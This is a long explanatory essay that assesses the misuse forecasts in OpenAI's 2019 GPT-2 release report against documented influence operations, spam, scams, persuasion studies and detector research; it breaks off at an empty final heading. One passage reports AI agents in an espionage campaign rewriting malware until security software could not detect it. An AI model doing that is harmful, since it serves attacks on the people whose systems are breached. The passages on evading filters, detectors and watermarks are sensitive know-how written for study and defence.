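# OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2: its misuse forecasts and what happened

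## The report and the forecasts it made

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019. Over the following nine months it published the model in four steps, smallest version first, because its staff feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, spam and impersonation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained OpenAI's choices. It came out in August 2019, and a revised version followed in November. Much of the report is about who would misuse such models, whether readers and software would be able to recognise machine-written text, and how the technology would spread. Seven years of evidence are now available to test those forecasts.

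### What OpenAI released, and when

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. OpenAI announced the model in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which includes samples that stay coherent for a page or more and also describes the model's failures. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects, and it occasionally described fires burning under water.

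OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). For that reason, it withheld the weights of the larger versions. Weights are a model's trained parameter values, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. A model whose weights anyone may download is now called open-weight. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor its use and ban users. OpenAI had no practical way to recall weights once strangers had copied them, so the order and timing of the releases mattered.

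"This decision, as well as our discussion of it, is an experiment," OpenAI wrote in February, adding that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and give the field more time for discussion. The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed to OpenAI a verdict that its post does not contain. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* recounts how the withholding itself became the story. OpenAI had claimed much less than "too dangerous to release", and anyone who treats that phrase as its prediction will call it a false alarm simply because the full model came out and no disaster followed.

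| 2019 | Model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Final version of the report, a stronger detector |

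(OpenAI's early posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In February OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months but made no commitment to release further models. In May it introduced the name "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses in which people could study each model and look for harm before the next one. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train an equivalent model. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a finding by one of its research partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan. OpenAI released the full model in November. Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI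 explained that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a "test case" of a complete staged release.

Four research groups worked with OpenAI during the pauses:

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation that language models write.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
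- The University of Texas at Austin asked whether statistical methods could still recognise GPT-2's output after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of texts so that it takes on their style or content. It also asked how well detection carries over from one model to another.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for social bias in the model's output, a subject on which the report also prints OpenAI's own findings.

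OpenAI's outside partners were not wholly independent. The model-sharing agreement required each partner to update OpenAI every four weeks and to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds.

The November version of the report adds papers by the Cornell and Middlebury teams. In it, Solaiman and colleagues also changed their August conclusion that they had seen "minimal potential for misuse" to "minimal evidence of planned misuse". The new wording is more careful because it concerns what OpenAI had observed and leaves open how the model could be misused.

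### Three tiers of misuser

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill and few resources, who might act from ideology or curiosity. Their example was the trolls who taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations, to post offensive messages. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skill who could build a malicious product, such as a tool that fills websites with spam. Hobbyists had already written programs that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, and malicious groups organise on both. The top tier was what security specialists call advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state. They may run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding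 who is behind them. People in any tier could be motivated by money, politics or a desire to cause chaos.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code, and only a few explicit public plans. The people discussing misuse showed little understanding of machine learning. Their discussions had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier surge to the publicity in February. In November OpenAI wrote, "We've seen no strong evidence of misuse so far."

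This finding is weaker evidence than it first appears. Until August, people on those forums could download only the two smallest models, and the full model was not public at any point in the period that the November summary covers. OpenAI also kept its monitoring method secret, reasonably, because its targets would move elsewhere if they knew where it was looking. As a result, nobody outside could check how thorough the search had been. Monitoring forums also works best for finding amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues expected state-scale groups to be the most capable misusers, but admitted that these groups are harder to observe, that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

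### The eight forecasts

The report and the blog posts of August and November contain the following predictions that can be checked against later events.

1. Low-skilled people pose a less immediate threat than OpenAI first thought, and the likeliest misusers are state-level groups. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that advanced persistent threats "are most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2". They saw "minimal immediate risk" of a finished malicious application from the middle tier.

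2. Spam and phishing are the misuses that people discuss most. OpenAI reported talk of using GPT-2 for "high-volume/low-yield operations", where a sender needs only a tiny share of recipients to respond. Strictly this is an observation about 2019. It becomes a forecast on the assumption that people will go on to do what they were talking about.

3. An easy public interface will open misuse to people without technical skill, at a time that is hard to predict. In 2019, running or adapting a model still took some knowledge of machine learning, although websites such as Talk to Transformer already let visitors type a prompt and read the result. Solaiman and colleagues expected better tools to narrow the gap between low-skilled and high-skilled attackers without closing it.

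4. Changes in text generation alone will not be enough for major misuse. Online platforms also rely on metadata, information about a message other than its words, such as the account, the network address and the timing. In footnote 20 of the final report, Solaiman and colleagues took "some reassurance" from this and wrote that a change in content generation "will not in itself be sufficient to enable major use". The context makes it plain that they meant misuse. They added that metadata was no panacea.

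5. People will find machine-written text harder to spot, and so will detectors, which are programs that judge from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Solaiman and colleagues thought that recognition by human readers would "likely become increasingly more difficult". OpenAI expected that "detection will be more challenging with increased model size". A detector can also go wrong in the other direction: its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written.

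6. Fine-tuning gives extremists consistent propaganda and makes detectors less reliable. OpenAI drew this from the Middlebury team's experiments and from its own tests, and stated flatly that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse".

7. Withholding a model cannot stop replication, models will move onto personal devices, and the skill needed to use them will fall. "Motivated actors can replicate language models without model release," OpenAI wrote in November. Solaiman and colleagues pointed to the falling cost of computing and to a version of the smallest GPT-2 that already ran on iPhones. They expected the skills and resources that users need, for good purposes and bad, to "decrease over time".

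8. Staged release combined with research partnerships will become standard practice for powerful models. In August OpenAI called the combination "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

### How to score them

Forecasters usually keep score with numbers. The Brier score, a common measure, takes the probability p that someone gave to each event, sets the outcome o at 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences:

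B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The eight forecasts can't be scored this way because none gives a probability or a date. Several use the word "likely", but one reader may take that to mean 55% and another 90%. Counting how many of the eight came true would not help much either, because some contain two or three separate claims and several would succeed or fail together. For example, if fine-tuning defeats detectors, that supports both forecasts 5 and 6.

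That leaves verbal labels, applied to the evidence up to December 2026:

- *Borne out*: events match the forecast in substance, and they could have gone against it.
- *Partly borne out*: one part came true and another did not, or the direction was right while something important about the size, the people or the means was wrong.
- *Not borne out*: the evidence goes against the forecast.
- *Too vague to score*: no plausible course of events would have shown it to be wrong, or the evidence that would settle it is out of reach.

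Forecast 7 shows why the last label is needed. It says that something will get easier "over time", which sets no deadline, so it deserves little credit unless the change was large and came reasonably soon. Forecast 3 gives a testable direction but explicitly leaves the timing open. Jack Clark, a co-author of the report, conceded in a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that one can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Forecast 1, taken literally, says that states had the means and the motive, which could be true even if no state ever used GPT-2. Later cases of misuse test a different claim, about who actually misused models, and mostly involve later models. They also include only those who were caught, and competent intelligence services are caught less often than careless spammers.

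In hindsight, forecasts 3 and 7 look obvious to anyone who has used a current chatbot, but the model Solaiman and colleagues had in 2019 still wrote about underwater fires. Hindsight can also make the worry seem sillier than it was, because GPT-2 was so weak. OpenAI came close to dismissing the worry this way in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that a new company post described the handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report who had since left the company, replied that none of the caution was based on that belief.

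The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The dangers that OpenAI named that February were ordinary ones: fake articles, impersonation, abuse and spam. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, did tell MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need past examples to learn from if it ever built human-level AI. That treats the release as a kind of rehearsal, but people can rehearse for a later system without believing that it will appear suddenly.

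## Records of misuse since 2019

In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues expected that somebody would eventually build a public interface for producing machine-written text at scale. Seven months later, in June 2020, OpenAI itself began letting outside developers use GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through an API. An API lets other people's programs send text to a model and receive its reply. Because OpenAI hosted GPT-3, it could watch what people did with the model instead of searching forums for discussion of it.

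OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years of GPT-3's use. OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model, and it found that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". It had designed its rules and detection largely around misleading political content, but it also found people writing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI didn't break down the hundreds of cases by type, so outsiders cannot tell how common political misuse was.

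OpenAI initially capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then suggested that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short comments, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk. Later cases only partly support this view.

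### Influence operations and their reach

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in 2024. That May it described five influence operations, and by October it had counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks of all kinds. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI: Cyber actors exploiting ChatGPT to influence elections* wrongly presents all of these as attempts to sway elections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and fraudulent employment schemes. These totals are not reliable evidence of trends, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

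Audience figures are more informative, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes some. OpenAI rated three operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (least impact) to 6 and was published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Category 3 means that material spread through several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means that it reached mainstream media.

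| Operation | Who ran it | What ChatGPT wrote | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Mainly Russian-speaking users, with hired help in Pakistan | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit reactions to typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell | A user who was probably in Russia | Articles on African politics, many under the name of an apparently invented scholar | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
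| Fish Food | Users linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | Social media posts and batches of comments | Over 150,000 views for the most-seen post of one batch | High 3 |

In the Rybar case, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful got 57 views, from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that AI-written content on its own was probably not the decisive factor in reach, and that the popularity of the accounts mattered more.

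The sample is small, and all six tweets were machine-written, so the comparison can't show how a human-written tweet from the same account would have done. It also leaves out cost. OpenAI worried in 2019 that language models would make disinformation cheaper, and Rybar may have saved a good deal of labour even if its readership never grew.

A much larger Chinese effort also struggled to find readers. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who went on to become Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad, involving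 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of social media accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines.

One of these reports recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the Takaichi campaign with at most four views. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

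Other operators had little difficulty obtaining text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that users in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its listed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The operation copied these articles even though it had access to ChatGPT, presumably because genuine scholarship looked more respectable. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but typical posts drew few views.

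The most successful cases came in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reported ratings of 4 and 5 for them and called them the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported, although two of the February cases had already barely reached category 4. The Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that false stories placed in established news outlets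 seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

Comments from unknown accounts mostly went unread, while full-length articles appeared in real news outlets and received higher ratings. This fits poorly with OpenAI's 2022 view that short comments might be the bigger danger.

Forecast 4, that changes in text generation will not be enough for major misuse, has held for influence operations, though for a somewhat different reason than Solaiman and colleagues gave. They were reassured that metadata helps platforms find and remove fake accounts, and the removals in the Takaichi campaign fit that. But the Rybar accounts stayed up long enough to collect views, and many had tens of thousands of followers. Their reach seems to have depended on those followers, and OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet pick up their posts. Operators who received higher ratings had got articles into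 news outlets.

The forecast is weaker for campaigns meant to frighten one person, which can do serious harm without a large readership. Chinese operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The ChatGPT user also wrote of dissidents who posted less or gave up under harassment. It is unclear how much machine-written text contributed to these campaigns, since what OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its own models.

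### Spam and fraud

Forecast 2, about spam and phishing, has an almost literal fulfilment in AkiraBot, a program that sends advertising through the contact forms and chat windows of small business websites. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* reconstructs it from archives of the program's code and logs, the oldest dating from September 2024. The research team, which belongs to the security company SentinelOne, found that AkiraBot worked as follows:

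1. It copied the text of a target website and drew keywords from it.
2. It sent these to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, along with the site's name, a template and an instruction to act as an assistant that writes marketing messages.
3. It posted the resulting message, which mentioned the target's business and offered to improve its ranking in search engines.

In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still difficult to make a model produce convincing template messages consistently without a lot of human oversight. AkiraBot did this routinely. Because each message was different, filters could no longer catch the campaign by looking for repeated wording. SentinelLABS counted more than 420,000 targeted websites in the logs, of which over 80,000 received a message. The logs do not record whether anybody bought the service.

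The model was only one component of AkiraBot, whose author also put great effort into defeating CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The program imitated the fonts, time zone, graphics and memory of an ordinary visitor's browser, and used commercial puzzle-solving services when that failed. It also sent its traffic through relays to disguise its origin and kept changing the web address it advertised. This supports forecast 4 as well, because variable text got around one kind of filter but the sender still had to fake the metadata.

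Fraudsters have used models in a more labour-intensive way. In the February report, OpenAI describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its paid advertisements targeted people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them to the messaging service Telegram. There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT continued the romance until a "mentor" began pressing the men for payments to complete a series of "missions". Each payment was larger than the last, and the workers called the final one the "kill".

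The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, help with the accounts, and write daily reports that gave each victim an estimated "kill" value. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were an important reason the scheme found victims.

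Forecast 2 has proved correct. AkiraBot matches the "high-volume/low-yield" pattern people discussed in 2019, and the medical spam on GPT-3 probably did too. The dating scam differs because its staff use a model to keep up long conversations in a language they may not speak. Solaiman and colleagues did not describe that use, though it fits their broader expectation that money would attract misusers.

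### Who came first

On the public record, misuse by ordinary users and spammers appears earlier than misuse by states. By early 2022, OpenAI was already stopping people with no evident state connection from misusing GPT-3, and it began publishing threat reports on state-linked users about two years later. Part of that gap may be because state-linked users are harder to catch. Solaiman and colleagues knew in 2019 that several governments were experimenting with language models, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep such experiments secret.

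Forecast 1 was partly correct. Solaiman and colleagues were right that amateurs and tool builders posed little immediate threat. OpenAI's published cases involve GPT-3 and later models, and AkiraBot, the kind of finished product they had in mind for the middle tier, appeared about five years after they called the immediate risk minimal. They were also right that states had the motive and the resources for misuse. However, nothing in OpenAI's 2022 review suggests that states were the most likely misusers in practice. By 2026, states were running the largest influence operations that OpenAI described, while a criminal trade also thrived.

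Forecast 3 was that an easy interface would open misuse to people without technical skill. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, let anyone type a request into a web page in plain language. The people discussing misuse on forums in 2019 had understood too little machine learning to get far with GPT-2, but using ChatGPT required no such knowledge. In one recent case, users who were probably in China posed as a consulting firm and drafted messages to US state officials and policy analysts. One of them told ChatGPT that they were novice programmers and asked for simple instructions for installing face-swapping software.

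The forecast has proved correct and may even have been too cautious, since Solaiman and colleagues expected some gap in ability between attackers to remain. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Its section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" describes a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator. Each attacked many victims on a scale that would have needed a team of specialists a year earlier. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so they show what a lone attacker can now achieve, and a typical one may achieve much less.

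Forecast 3 gave no date, which turned out to matter a great deal. In the 2024 essay that Willison quotes, Jack Clark applied to AI risk forecasts a traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. An investor who correctly expects a crash can go bankrupt waiting for it. OpenAI heard people discussing spam in 2019, reported spammers on GPT-3 in 2022, and disabled an AkiraBot access key only after the program had been running for months in 2024 and 2025. A developer that had withheld its model until the threat became visible would have waited years. *GPT2, Five Years On*, a forum page about Clark's essay, includes a suggestion that more people, some of them linked to governments, should track what models can do, because so many policy disputes rest on different guesses about the speed of progress.

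### What developers cannot see

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies monitoring their own customers. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because a user asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and learned that it had gone ahead when the same user later asked ChatGPT to polish a report. The operators ran their other models on their own computers, where no developer could monitor them. Some people also divide their work among companies. The user behind No Bell, for example, had ChatGPT write instructions for making images with Google's Gemini.

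Misuse on a developer's own servers can escape notice too. AkiraBot's archives show that it used OpenAI access keys from September 2024. When OpenAI announced that it had disabled a key, it thanked SentinelOne for the research. Many harmful requests look harmless individually; a scammer's request for a translation, for example, resembles anyone else's. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour, as the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* explains, but a few requests may not be enough to reveal one.

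Outside investigators can fill some of the gap. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed records of prompts that Cisco's security researchers had collected from attackers' machines. The records cover tools from several companies, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, whereas a developer sees only its own users. But they still concern models in the cloud, and they include only attackers whose machines the researchers managed to examine.

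Impact is harder to establish than use. Much of what OpenAI knows about results comes from operators' reports to their bosses, which they have an incentive to exaggerate. View counts are more objective, but they don't show whether opinions changed, which researchers have studied separately in experiments. OpenAI is also an interested party. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of Chinese accounts, one that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and another with links to accounts that accused ChatGPT of leaking user data. OpenAI did state that it found no meaningful spread beyond the operations themselves, which is some evidence of candour.

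These gaps affect some scores more than others. Forecasts 2 and 3 need only documented examples, and there are plenty. Forecast 1 compares groups, so a bias in who gets caught could reverse the ranking. The best counterexample to Forecast 4 would be an operation good enough to fool everyone, but such an operation would be missing from the evidence.

### Misuse that the 2019 report left out

Solaiman and colleagues were concerned with text that people would read and did not discuss using a language model to break into computers. By 2022 OpenAI was preparing for malware written with Codex, its programming model. Anthropic now reports cases of surveillance, biological misuse and weapons development as well as hacking. In one espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to Russia, AI agents tested whether security software could detect the attackers' malware and rewrote the malware until it went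 undetected. The same group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another case, criminals who had broken into a software provider collected login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

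## Experiments on readers and detectors

Researchers have tested whether readers believe machine-written text, notice that a machine wrote it, or change their minds because of it, starting with a survey that OpenAI cited in November 2019 as a reason to release the full GPT-2.

### The Cornell surveys

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain surveyed readers of GPT-2's news stories several times. At first a person picked out the best few of each model's attempts, as a propagandist might. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, against 83% for genuine New York Times articles. For the follow-up, which Solaiman and colleagues printed as an appendix, Kreps and McCain did without the human selector:

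1. OpenAI had each of the three larger models write 300 stories, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.
2. A program removed advertisements and other stray text.
3. For each model, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each.
4. They rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

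The mean score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The last two scores did not differ significantly. The 774-million-parameter model was already public by November, so OpenAI needed to know how much more harm the full model could do. The 0.19-point gain suggested it could do little more, and OpenAI wrote that this made it "more inclined to release" the model.

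However, a survey of this size could easily have missed a real difference. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 would be 2 × √(2/200) = 0.2 points, and the survey would reliably have detected only gaps of more than half a point. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better, which matters because a propagandist can discard the failures. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

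One news story is also weak evidence for a decision about a general-purpose model. The story described a distant seizure that few readers could check, and the result may not apply to the phishing, abuse and impersonation that OpenAI also feared. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, smallest first, so differences between the batches of recruits may also have affected the scores.

The readers' comments are more informative than the averages. One reader complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, while another praised a story from the same model as well researched. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none wrote that the author might not be human.

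### Belief, detection and persuasion

A reader can therefore reject a story without suspecting that a machine wrote it. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the journal version of the Cornell work, found that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change views on policy. (Brundage worked for OpenAI.) Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* reported that readers could point to grammatical and factual errors in a story and still conclude that it was authentic.

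Later models are far better at changing minds, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

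The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed a model down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at telling when their partner was making things up. This resembles the Cornell finding that readers explained away GPT-2's mistakes.

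Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, although later corrections reversed the increase. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but an operator who runs an open-weight model can leave that instruction out.

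*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment with 19 models in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling the computing power would add about half a point. The rate may not hold for models as weak as GPT-2, but it suggests that the small gap in the Cornell survey was not a fluke of one news story.

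These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but that too was a survey experiment whose participants had agreed to take part.

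In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Even so, concealment gave it no visible advantage, so defenders who concentrate on spotting machine-written text may do little to prevent persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

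### How well people spot machine text

The first half of forecast 5 was that people would find machine text harder to recognise. Solaiman and colleagues cited a 2019 experiment in which untrained online workers already performed at about chance, so ordinary readers had little room to get worse. Students whom the researchers had first taken through some examples did much better.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found the same divide with newer models. Four people who rarely or never wrote with language models were confident in their judgments, but they caught 57% of machine-written articles and mislabeled about 52% of human-written ones as machine-written. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% and mislabeled about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

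The practised readers recognised AI-written articles by words that models often use, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and by formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Paraphrasing the articles did not fool them. But Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five readers for their resemblance to an earlier participant who had done very well. One of the five still caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, and none of those that o1-pro wrote when told to seem human. The group's vote worked because the other four made up for that reader's misses.

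The forecast was right about casual readers but too pessimistic about practised ones, although Solaiman and colleagues said that education and better tools would help.

### OpenAI's detector and the base-rate problem

OpenAI published two detectors in 2019. The first, released in May, classified texts by how often words and pairs of words appeared in them. When GPT-2 drew each word in proportion to its predicted probability, this detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model and 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

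The November detector used RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text rather than write it. RoBERTa can look at the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 sees only what came before. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa on passages from GPT-2 and from the web pages used to train GPT-2, until it could sort one from the other. It reached about 95% accuracy on the full model's output. Two things could lower that figure:

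- *An unfamiliar sampling method.* Sampling is the way a program picks each next word from the model's predictions. OpenAI trained one version of the detector on text for which GPT-2 could choose only among its 40 likeliest words. It scored 99% on more text of that kind and 50%, no better than a coin toss, when GPT-2 could choose any word. Training on nucleus sampling, which draws from a pool of likely words that grows and shrinks with the model's certainty, gave a version that scored between 94% and 97% on all the methods tested.
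- *Short texts.* Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts.

Even 95% is much less useful than it sounds, because most posts on a typical platform come from people. Let p be the share of texts that machines wrote, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

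If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds catches 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 human posts, which is 4,950, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags 999 machine posts and 99 human ones, and about 91% of its flags are correct. At 99.99% accuracy, 99% are correct. This explains why OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, when its own methods reached the low to mid-90s. The result depends heavily on the share of posts that are machine-written. If it were a fifth, about 83% of the 95% detector's flags would be correct.

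### Detection after ChatGPT

OpenAI released another text classifier in January 2023. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if one text in a hundred were machine-written, fewer than 3% of the classifier's flags would be correct. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Some researchers concluded that detection was bound to fail. Solaiman and colleagues had already sketched the argument: a good enough model would reproduce the full pattern of human writing, leaving nothing in the text to detect. In mathematical form, the argument uses the total variation distance, D, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. For every possible detector,

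t ≤ f + D

If D is 0.1 and the detector wrongly flags no more than 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 11% of machine texts. If D is zero, the detector flags human and machine texts equally often.

The inequality is correct, but D need not shrink as models improve. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like rather than to imitate the whole range of human writing, and this produces a recognisable style. D also grows with the amount of text, so a thousand comments from one account may reveal a good deal even when a single comment reveals nothing. In 2019, the Middlebury team found that fine-tuning sharply reduced the accuracy of Grover, another model that doubled as a detector, but noted that a few flags across a network could still justify suspicion if the detector almost never flagged human text. Grouping texts by account or network requires metadata, so detectors and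 metadata work best together.

Watermarking is meant to keep D large. A developer uses a secret key to favour certain words at each step, too slightly for a reader to notice, and anyone with the key can check whether those words appear unusually often. Russell and colleagues note that this needs the developer's cooperation, and somebody running an open-weight model can switch it off. Heavy paraphrasing can also remove the signal.

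### Recent tests of detectors

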